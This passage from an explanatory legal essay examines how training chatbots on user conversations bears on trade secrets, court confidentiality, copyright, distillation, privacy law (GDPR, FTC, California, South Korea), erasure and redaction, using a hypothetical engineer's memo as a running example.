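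Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, and that she had no real choice about accepting them. The court held that neither point mattered, because the test is whether she had kept the information secret.

This is a weak precedent for a firm that takes precautions. It comes from one trial court, and the plaintiff alleged no safeguards. The court didn't discuss whether OpenAI had trained on her chats or whether she could have opted out. Trinidad also disclosed her own ideas, whereas the engineer would be disclosing the firm's. A firm that had banned personal chatbot accounts and trained its staff could argue that it took reasonable measures and an employee ignored them. I expect that argument would carry some weight, but no court in these cases has ruled on it.

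The legal loss also doesn't depend on the training method. If a court followed *Trinidad*, the firm could lose its rights in the supplier's price even if the company used the memo only to train a reward model, or never trained on it.

### Consumer terms and business terms

Business accounts are generally exempt from training by default, but a firm needs more than a promise not to train. Ropes & Gray advises looking for terms that also restrict human review, require confidentiality, and give the customer the right to delete data and audit the provider. Practical Law's *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* warns that a firm can lose trade-secret protection by uploading files, just as it can by typing prompts.

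A federal magistrate judge in Colorado set a similar standard in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), where a man suing his former employer without a lawyer was using AI to prepare his case. The order bars both sides from putting confidential material, which can include trade secrets, into an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider to store or use it for training. The contract must also limit disclosure to third parties and let the user have the material deleted. The judge accepted that this would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap tools.

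Switching off training in a consumer account would probably not meet that standard, because companies make exceptions for feedback and safety reviews. Coding tools can involve more parties. If a Cursor customer turns off Privacy Mode, some of the outside companies that run Cursor's models may temporarily store inputs and outputs.

### Are chats confidential in court?

Courts disagree about whether people can keep their chats out of a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled on about 31 documents recording conversations between Claude and Bradley Heppner, an executive accused by prosecutors of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Heppner had used Claude to work out possible defences. He argued that the documents were protected by attorney–client privilege and by the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

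Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, rejected both arguments because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff also found that the chats weren't confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties.

The policy Rakoff cites dates from February 2025, before Anthropic made training on consumers' chats the default. He doesn't consider in the ruling whether Anthropic trained on Heppner's chats. A policy that permits training can therefore weaken a claim to confidentiality even if no training takes place.

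Other courts have been more protective. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell reasoned that people can expect some privacy in email even though it also passes through other companies' systems. Work-product protection normally ends only when someone discloses the material to an opponent or makes an opponent much more likely to get it, and using a chatbot does neither. A federal court in Michigan had reached the same conclusion in February 2026, and the Texas Business Court followed in June, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The Texas judge still ordered the plaintiff to hand over the case documents it had shared with ChatGPT.

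In August 2026, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to seal documents because a litigant had already uploaded redacted copies to a consumer version of Claude, as Reed Smith's *Uploading Litigation Documents to Public AI Tools May Defeat Sealing* reports.

The more protective rulings do little to help the engineer's firm. They cover a litigant's own preparation for a case, and that protection is hard to waive, whereas trade secret protection depends on the owner's precautions. In *Morgan*, for example, the same order that protected the plaintiff's work with AI also barred putting the employer's confidential documents into ordinary chatbots.

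### What if the secret reaches a competitor?

A competitor that learned the supplier's price by asking an ordinary question might have done nothing wrong. US law forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or deception, but allows independent development and the use of public information. If a chatbot gave the price to anyone who asked, the price might also stop being secret. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) raises the concern that AI tools could make secrets "generally known" or "readily ascertainable". But Ropes & Gray think deliberate extraction could still support a claim.

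The firm would also struggle to prove where the information came from. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses a case in which xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets taken by former xAI employees. The judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't connected OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft, so the court never had to decide how a plaintiff could prove that a company had used a stolen secret. Know-how would be the hardest to trace, because a model might have suggested pausing the cooling anyway.

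### Who owns the prompts and the answers?

Under OpenAI's consumer terms, users keep their rights in what they type, and OpenAI transfers to them any rights it has in the answers. Users allow the company to use both to improve its services, subject to their settings, and warrant that they have the rights needed to submit what they type.

A user who owns an answer may still have no copyright in it, because US copyright law requires a human author. The engineer's 60-token summary might have no copyright of its own, although the memo's copyright would still cover any sentences the summary copied.

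The engineer probably doesn't own the memo either. Employers usually own what their staff write at work, and the engineer can't license the firm's copyright without its authority. The warranty may let OpenAI seek compensation from the engineer, but it doesn't bind the firm. OpenAI would need the firm's permission or a legal exception to train on the memo lawfully. The same problem arises when a student uploads a textbook chapter or a programmer pastes in someone else's code, and OpenAI usually can't tell who owns the material.

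### Where training can infringe copyright

A developer might infringe copyright by copying a work to train on it, by distributing or keeping a model whose weights contain a copy, or by letting the model output the work. The main court cases concern books, song lyrics, photographs and legal summaries, so applying them to conversations is an inference.

Every training method involves the first kind of copying. Even a company that uses a conversation only as an RL prompt or as input to a reward model has to copy it. In the US, the question is then whether the copying was fair use, an exception that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work.

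In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, though one warned that such copying will often be illegal. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) adds that Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. In the Meta case, the judge called market harm the most important factor and found that the plaintiffs hadn't proved any, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

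By inference, these rulings favour companies that train on chats. Such a company gets the memo from a user under a contract, not from a pirate site. The firm that owns the memo would also find it hard to show lost sales, because nobody sells copies of an internal memo. The owner of an expensive market report that subscribers paste into chatbots would have a stronger case.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a different result in September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo paired a legal question, often based on a Westlaw headnote (a short case summary), with several passages from court opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The court held that the headnotes were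 original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them didn't qualify as fair use.

ROSS's product only returned passages from court opinions, which have no copyright, and wrote no text of its own. The company lost even though its users never saw a copied headnote. Its training data, which paired each question with several graded answers, looks rather like the data for a reward model. By inference, a company can't assume that a method is lawful just because the model memorises little. But the court stressed that ROSS was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, and a general chatbot doesn't compete with the engineer's memo.

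The decision remains contested. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported that ROSS asked the full court to reconsider, claiming that the judges had "asked the wrong question" at every turn. The court refused on 2 December 2026, and ROSS plans to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

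### Can the weights themselves be a copy?

Courts in Munich and London disagreed in November 2025, within days of each other, on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a copyrighted work. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model's weights, and that it could call this a copy without knowing exactly how memorisation works. It noted that the model often gave the memorised tokens probabilities close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

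EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to training the model. The law firm CMS adds that the court refused to infer that the lyrics' owners had consented and held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

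The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. It found that the generator's weights don't contain or reproduce the photographs, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports.

Research on memorisation supports part of each ruling, since models memorise some texts but not most of their training data. Asking whether a model contains a copy of a particular work would make more sense than asking whether models contain copies in general.

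Under the Munich court's reasoning, the training method matters a lot. Fine-tuning on the memo many times could leave a copy in the weights, while using it once as an RL prompt probably wouldn't. It is less clear how the court would treat a passage that a model has memorised but has only a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of writing. OpenAI decided to appeal, and MLex expects memorisation to be the central issue (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*). Bird & Bird notes that the case could also reach the EU's highest court (*Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*).

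Output is the easiest of the three to recognise as copying. Smith's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* reports that in October 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss authors' claims based on what ChatGPT writes. But in the US, the owner of an American work must normally register the copyright before suing. This would be an obstacle for most people whose chats leaked, since hardly anyone registers an internal memo. Trinidad's copyright claim failed for lack of registration.

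### When a competitor distils the chatbot

AI companies have their own dispute over know-how. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, but rivals can still collect those answers and train on them.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

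The simplest legal argument against a rival that distills a model is breach of contract, though this works only if the rival accepted the terms. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* considers whether distillation could also be theft of trade secrets. AI companies guard their models' weights and spend heavily to produce them. A rival that opened accounts under false names to collect answers might be using deception, which US law treats as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

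On the other side, distillation is common and no law specifically forbids it. US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it), and a chatbot shows its answers to every customer. Copyright may not prevent distillation either, since the answers may have no human author and OpenAI gives its users any rights it has in them. Ropes & Gray points to a pending case on a related question, *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, about whether a chatbot's hidden instructions can be a trade secret if a competitor extracts them with deceptive prompts.

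The contract argument seems the strongest, but it protects the AI company, not the people whose conversations trained the model. If the chatbot had learned to recommend pausing the cooling, the rival's model could learn this from the chatbot's ordinary answers. The engineer's firm has no contract with the rival and would have to trace the idea back through two models to a single chat.

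## What does privacy law require of each use?

Privacy law applies to the engineer's memo as soon as a company stores it, whichever training method the company later uses. But the method affects whether the trained model itself contains personal data. If the model does, people named in conversations may have rights over it as well as the logs.

Only part of the memo is personal data. If the client is a person, their name is personal data, and so is anything else the memo reveals about them. The access key normally isn't, and the supplier's price counts only if the supplier is an individual, such as a sole trader.

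### What European law requires before training

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting it, storing it and training on it. The company needs a legal basis for each purpose. For consumers' chats, the realistic choices are the user's consent and the company's "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent.

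The main guidance on applying legitimate interest to AI is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. The EDPB wrote the opinion at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises many of the large American technology companies.

A company relying on legitimate interest must first have a lawful and specific aim. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot can be one. The company must then show that it needs the personal data and has no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim. This is harder to show for the client's name, because a model can learn to summarise memos just as well with a made-up name in them. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones when the details don't matter to the training.

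Finally, the company must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, taking into account whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. According to the EDPB, mentioning training in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation. The EDPB also cites a 2023 case against Meta. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could justify large-scale processing that users didn't expect, especially if they were children.

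The GDPR's purpose limitation rule also restricts how companies can reuse data. The engineer submitted the memo to get a summary, so training on it is a second purpose. A company can announce both purposes before the conversation starts. If it decides later to train on old chats, it must show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or find another justification, such as fresh consent.

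When a company relies on legitimate interest to process people's data, they can object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB recommends also offering an opt-out that requires no reason, before training begins. Switches in chatbot settings can provide this opt-out for users, but the engineer's client has no account and so cannot use one.

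Stricter rules cover "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sex life. A company may not process these without a specific exception, such as explicit consent. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Users often tell chatbots about their illnesses, so this is a serious problem for training on chats. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* observes that, on a strict reading, the ban would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

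### When does a model contain personal data?

According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information about a person can remain "absorbed" in its weights and is still personal data when encoded as numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are "insignificant" for every person whose data the company used: the probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and the probability that the data would appear in answers to queries, whether or not anyone sought it.

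Regulators assess both by considering all the means that the company or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. The factors include the training data, the training procedure, the cost and time involved, the available technology, and any extra information an attacker might have. The training method therefore has legal consequences. If fine-tuning leads a model to repeat the client's name and RL doesn't, the same memo could leave personal data in the fine-tuned model but not in the RL-trained one.

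The legal test closely matches what researchers measure. The EDPB explicitly includes probabilistic extraction, so a single greedy answer proves little. It also tells regulators to look at differential privacy, methods that reduce overfitting, and the ratio of training data to model weights. But passing a test for known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

The cost of extraction can decide a case. Ahmed and colleagues spent less than three dollars extracting most of a Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If extracting the engineer's memo would take hundreds of thousands of tries, a regulator could conclude that a stranger would be unlikely to do it. The regulator could reach a different view if the model had open weights or a competitor already held an old draft. The EDPB likewise expects different levels of testing for a public model and one that only a company's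 employees can use.

The Hamburg DPA had reached the opposite conclusion in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only abstract relationships between them, so the weights contain nothing that relates to a particular person. On this view, merely storing a model isn't processing under the GDPR. As Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains, people could still ask for information about the system's inputs and outputs, or ask to have them corrected or deleted.

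The law firm MoFo (2024) notes that Denmark's regulator took the same position as Hamburg's. According to the firm, this position means that people have no rights over the model itself and that a developer's unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for others to use the model. Training must still comply with the GDPR, because the developer handles ordinary text at that stage.

Hamburg's argument describes most training text fairly well, since models can't reproduce most of it, but it is much weaker for memorised text. A model that can write out a whole novel has clearly stored it, and a name and address stored in the same way would seem to relate to a person. A compressed file contains no readable sentences either, and that doesn't make its contents anonymous.

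The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes an intermediate view in which the prompt is the means of identifying a person, and the test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt. Someone might well ask a chatbot about the engineer's client by name, but few people would type the memo's first 50 tokens. On this view, the answer depends on how people use a model as well as on how a company trained it, which seems sensible but leaves developers with little certainty.

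### European decisions on OpenAI and Meta

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had failed to inform users properly, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). It also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's failure to report a data breach.

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Italian regulator's whole decision, including the fine, because the regulator had no authority to make it, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator in that country. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the Italian regulator should have handed the case to Ireland's.

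The court never considered whether the training was lawful, a question that will presumably go to the Irish regulator. The court had already suspended the fine in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe: One Fine, Zero Survivors* (2026).

Meta has done better on the merits. It planned to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, and on people's conversations with Meta AI. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. In May 2025 the regulator let the training go ahead after Meta improved its notices and objection forms, among other changes.

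That month, a consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused, holding in urgent proceedings that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar application in August 2025 because it saw no urgency.

The Cologne dispute centred on public posts, which search engines can already show to anyone. The engineer's memo was never public, and the client didn't choose to give it to an AI company. Both facts would make it harder for a company to win the same argument about chats. However, chatbot users have a direct relationship with the company and can see its settings. The EDPB treats this as relevant to what they should expect.

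### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The EU may soon add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Member states still opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They had changed their minds by 21 October, when they agreed on the negotiating position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

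Their text includes a new Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating AI. Companies would still have to provide safeguards and respect the right to object. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) predicts that the balancing test will remain, because it is part of legitimate interest.

The privacy organisation noyb disagrees, arguing in *AI* that the new article would make companies' interests prevail almost automatically and that the safeguards only repeat existing duties. KIberblick's reading seems closer to the wording, which refers to the existing legal basis instead of replacing it. But noyb also points out that the article would cover old chats and people who have never been customers of an AI company, who could include the engineer's client.

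The member states also want a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if deletion isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would help a company that finds a few diagnoses among millions of general chats, but a company that trained on conversations from its own health chatbot would struggle to argue that it collected the health data by accident.

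The definition of personal data would stay the same, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the text includes new rules for pseudonymised data, in which a company has removed names or replaced them with codes. Such data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. If the engineer's AI company removed the client's name from the memo and sent it to a contractor, the GDPR might not apply to the contractor's use of the memo, unless the contractor was working on the company's behalf.

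None of this is law yet, so in December 2026 companies still have to comply with the existing GDPR. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. The European Parliament isn't due to settle its own position until February 2027, and the final negotiations can't begin before then. Its political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), and noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy.

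### The United States: broken promises and deleted models

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company's legal risk depends heavily on what it has promised users.

In February 2024 the FTC warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its terms to allow AI training and tell customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The warning built on older cases, including a 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which had begun renting out customers' details after promising not to. Whether a company has broken a promise does not depend on the training method it uses. A company that shows users a clear notice and applies the change only to new chats is in a much stronger position.

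The FTC can also demand that a company delete a model. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its users' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about when it applied facial recognition and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos. The FTC didn't have to show that anyone could extract a photo from the models.

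The 2023 settlement with Amazon over Alexa recordings did not require the company to delete Alexa's existing models, though it is often cited as another model deletion order. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely, had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked, and had used the recordings to improve Alexa. Amazon disputed the allegations but paid a $25 million penalty. The settlement barred it from creating or improving any model with voice data that people had asked it to delete.

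These remedies came from settlements, so they don't bind courts in later cases. Everalbum's models were also small compared with a leading chatbot, in which one person's data is mixed with trillions of other tokens. The FTC has not yet ordered anyone to delete a model like that, and a company would certainly argue that deletion was out of proportion to a few wrongly kept chats.

California's consumer privacy act, the broadest state privacy law, gives residents the right to see and delete data that a company has collected from them. Companies must also limit their use of the data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Residents can opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, but this doesn't generally stop a company from training its own model on its customers' chats.

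Since January 2025, California's privacy act has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This resembles the EDPB's test and likewise makes memorisation legally relevant. But the act sets no threshold for how likely the output must be, and courts have not yet decided whether a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

Lawsuits over training on people's messages have had mixed results. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had used private messages to train AI, then dropped the case within days after LinkedIn provided evidence that it hadn't.

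Two other cases went further under California's wiretapping law, which forbids outsiders from listening in on a private communication without consent. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google, whose AI software processed the calls. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in February 2025. At that stage, the callers only had to allege that Google could use the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. Another federal judge took a similar approach that August in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, which concerned an AI system that handled restaurant orders by phone.

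Neither ruling decided whether the company had broken the law. Both also concerned a company listening to other people's conversations. A person who types into ChatGPT is communicating with OpenAI's own service, which makes a wiretapping claim harder. Such a claim is stronger when a shop or a bank uses another company's chatbot to talk to its customers.

### South Korea: the Scatter Lab findings

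The clearest official finding that a company wrongly trained a chatbot on private conversations comes from South Korea. In April 2021 its privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab, which made the chatbot Iruda, a total of 103.3 million won (about $93,000).

Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed to the training because the privacy policies for its two earlier apps mentioned "new service development", and it treated logging in as consent. The regulator rejected this, finding that people who had submitted their messages to learn how a partner felt about them couldn't have expected the company to use those messages to build a chatbot. The engineer's memo raises much the same problem, because a broad phrase such as "improving our services" may not tell users that a company will train a model on their documents.

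The regulator also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent, handled information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. Scatter Lab also broke the rules on pseudonymised data by publishing files of messages on GitHub that still contained details that could identify people. These findings didn't depend on how much Iruda's model had memorised.

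In June 2025, the Seoul court awarded affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each (about $70 to $300), with the larger sums going to people whose sensitive data Scatter Lab had exposed. The company has appealed. Paying 100,000 won to each of the 600,000 people whose messages it used would cost 60 billion won, several hundred times the fine.

### People who never agreed to anything

The engineer can read the chatbot's terms and change its settings, but the client can't. Under the EDPB's definitions, the client's details are "third-party data", because the company didn't get them from the client. The client has the same basic rights under the GDPR as the engineer. The company must normally inform people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company will usually rely on that exception, since it has no contact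 details for most of the people its users mention.

The client would have even more trouble in California. The right to deletion there covers only data that a company collected from the person making the request, and the company collected the client's name from the engineer.

Consent doesn't solve the problem either. The engineer's agreement to training doesn't cover the client. If someone tells a chatbot about a sister's cancer, the sister hasn't given the explicit consent that the GDPR requires for health data. In the Meta case, the Cologne court applied the ban on processing sensitive data less strictly for third parties mentioned in public posts, reasoning that it takes effect once the person asks the company to remove the data. That is workable for public posts, which the person can find, but the sister may never learn that the chat exists.

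Children get extra protection. Under the GDPR, companies that rely on consent need a parent's permission for users under 16, though countries can lower this age to 13. US federal law protects the data of children under 13, and the FTC has enforced it against AI models as well as databases. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. Under rules the FTC revised in 2025, companies need separate consent from a parent before giving a child's data to another company for AI training, and they can't keep children's data indefinitely.

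These rules mostly depend on knowing who is a child. King and colleagues found that several companies admit teenage users but don't explain whether they train on those users' chats. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's behaviour also puts the child's data in an adult's account, where age checks don't protect it.

Health data has less protection in American chatbots than many users probably assume. The main federal law on medical privacy, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. It protects a diagnosis in a hospital's records, but usually not the same diagnosis if the patient types it into an ordinary chatbot. The FTC can still act if the chatbot company breaks its promises, and some states, including Washington, have separate laws on consumer health data.

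### The engineer's memo under each training method

The GDPR covers the stored chat, any copy in a training set, and the work of filtering and reviewing it, whichever training method is used. The methods differ only in how the GDPR applies to the trained model. The table applies the EDPB's test to the client's name, using results from the memorisation experiments. No regulator has made these comparisons.

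| Use of the memo | Is the name a training target? | Could the model contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, one copy | Yes | Unlikely, but more likely if the name recurs in many chats |
| Fine-tuning on the whole chat, many passes | Yes | Quite likely |
| Fine-tuning on the summary only | Yes, because the summary includes it | Possible |
| Soft distillation on the memo | Only as far as the teacher predicts it | Less likely than with fine-tuning |
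| Hard distillation | If the teacher repeats it | Possible |
| Direct preference learning | If the preferred answer includes it | Possible, with mixed evidence |
| RL prompt | If the model repeats it in its own answer | Unlikely |
| Reward model only | No | Very unlikely in the chatbot, untested in the reward model |
| Statistics over many users | No | No, if the groups are large enough |

A company can't use one favourable row to declare its whole model anonymous, because the likelihood of extraction must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Large chatbots probably fail that test already because of what they learned from the web. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, could give some real Enron email addresses before Zhang and Mireshghallah trained it further. But a model that contains an Enron employee's address doesn't necessarily contain anything about the engineer's client, whose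 rights over the weights still depend on the client's own data.

### Does "we only use it for RL" lower the legal risk?

Using a chat only as an RL prompt, rather than for fine-tuning, lowers one part of the risk, because the chat is less likely to leave personal data in the model's weights. A company could cite this when it weighs its interests against its users', or when it argues that deleting a model would be disproportionate.

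The claim doesn't cover what the company does before training. The company still needs a legal basis to store the memo and use it as a prompt, and a separate exception if the memo contains health data. It must still explain what it does with the data and respect objections. If contractors read the chat to rate its answers, they have seen the client's name even if the model never memorises it. Scatter Lab's fine and the FTC's case against Everalbum were both based on how the companies obtained, used or kept data.

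A model's weights may fail the EDPB's test even if the rate of memorisation is low, because the test applies to each person separately. RL can also make data from earlier training easier to extract, so a model that passes the test after pretraining might fail it after RL, even if the chats used for RL contain no personal data.

The term "RL" is also too vague to establish that a model is anonymous. It covers live RL on recorded answers too, and a company might stretch it to include training on a user's own corrections. A regulator would need to know which text the model learned to write, how many times it trained on each chat, and what extraction tests found. The EDPB expects companies to document their design choices and test results, and a company that can't support its claim of anonymity may breach the GDPR for that reason alone.

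In the US, a company could create a new risk by promising to use chats only for RL. If it then includes them in fine-tuning, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive.

### What can erasure mean after training?

Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company to erase their personal data if, for example, the company no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep it after the person objects. For the logs, this is straightforward in principle, because the company can delete the memo and any copies in training sets unless it has a legal reason to keep them.

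The copies may be hard to find. Companies often separate chats from accounts before training, which protects the engineer's identity but makes the engineer's chats harder to locate. The memo still isn't anonymous after this separation, because it names the client. The company could search its training sets for that name, but it would have to distinguish the client from other people with the same name.

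Hamburg and the EDPB disagree about the weights. In Hamburg's view, the client has no right to have the model changed and can make requests only about its inputs and outputs. A filter that blocks the client's details would probably satisfy such a request. Under the EDPB's test, a filter makes the details less likely to appear in an answer but does not stop someone with direct access to the weights from extracting them. If the details can be extracted, they remain personal data that the company holds.

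According to the EDPB, regulators may then fine the company, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself. In choosing a remedy, they must consider how serious the violation was, how much data it involved, and whether a fix such as retraining is technically and financially feasible. A regulator is therefore unlikely to order the deletion of a leading chatbot over one memo, but it might do so for a small model fine-tuned on a few thousand unlawfully obtained chats.

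Unlawful training can also affect companies that had no part in it, because the EDPB expects the buyer of a model that still contains personal data to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier violation shouldn't make that use unlawful. A developer facing such a violation therefore has a strong reason to choose training methods that memorise little.

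Distillation makes erasure harder to trace. Deleting a teacher model doesn't change a student that has already learned from it. Under the EDPB's approach, a regulator would have to test the student separately, because it may or may not have inherited the client's details. Everalbum's settlement covered any model developed with users' photos, but no regulator appears to have decided whether similar wording would apply to a student trained only on another model's answers.

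The best time to exercise these rights is before training. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable interval between collecting data and using it, so that people can object or ask for erasure. Cursor's live RL, with its five-hour cycle, leaves almost no time for this. An engineer who noticed the next morning that a file contained the client's name could still have the log deleted, but by then Cursor could have released several new versions of the model.

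## What reduces the risk, and what does it cost?

A model can't memorise a conversation that the company leaves out of training. Companies can also reduce the risk from the conversations they do use, but most methods make the model less accurate, take more computing power or discard useful data, and some protect much less than they appear to.

### Leaving conversations out

Most AI companies don't train on business customers' conversations by default. This removes the training risk completely for those customers, but the companies lose text that would probably teach a model a lot about professional work. The protection fails if the engineer pastes the memo into a personal account, even a paid one. For example, Google's help pages on training in Gemini don't distinguish between free and paid plans, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026).

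Deleting chats quickly limits how many later models can train on them and how much a thief could take from the logs. It doesn't help if a model trains on the chats before they're deleted, which could easily happen with Cursor's five-hour training cycle.

### Removing names and keys

*WildChat* is the best public test of redaction on real chats. Its creators tried to remove personal details before publishing it. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), they used two programs, Microsoft's Presidio and another that recognises names, along with their own rules for details such as phone numbers, email addresses and credit cards. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) then ran a different Microsoft detector on a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it still flagged identifying details in over 70% of users' queries.

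That figure overstates the failure, because the detector counts the names of organisations and can't distinguish real people from fictional characters. But the researchers checked the rarer categories, such as email and street addresses, by hand. Almost all of those labels were correct, and many of the details belonged to real people. None of the strings labelled as international bank account numbers were account numbers, but most were access tokens for online services, similar to the engineer's key.

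Newer tools do better on some kinds of text. OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a small model that marks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses and secrets such as passwords. It found 98% of the labelled text in a synthetic benchmark. In a collection of source code, it found 96.5% of the real credential text, but a quarter of what it flagged wasn't secret. When OpenAI removed surrounding clues, such as the mention of a phone near a phone number, the model found only 58% of the details and 36% of the secrets.

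Results also vary with the type of document. *RedactionBench* (2026) gave Privacy Filter an average score of 0.78 on academic text, 0.64 on emails and 0.23 on computer logs, which coding assistants often read. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which compares Privacy Filter with the researchers' own tool, reports that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of criminal-case texts. This could be consistent with the 98%, because a program that finds 98% of names has a 64% chance of missing at least one in a document with 50 of them.

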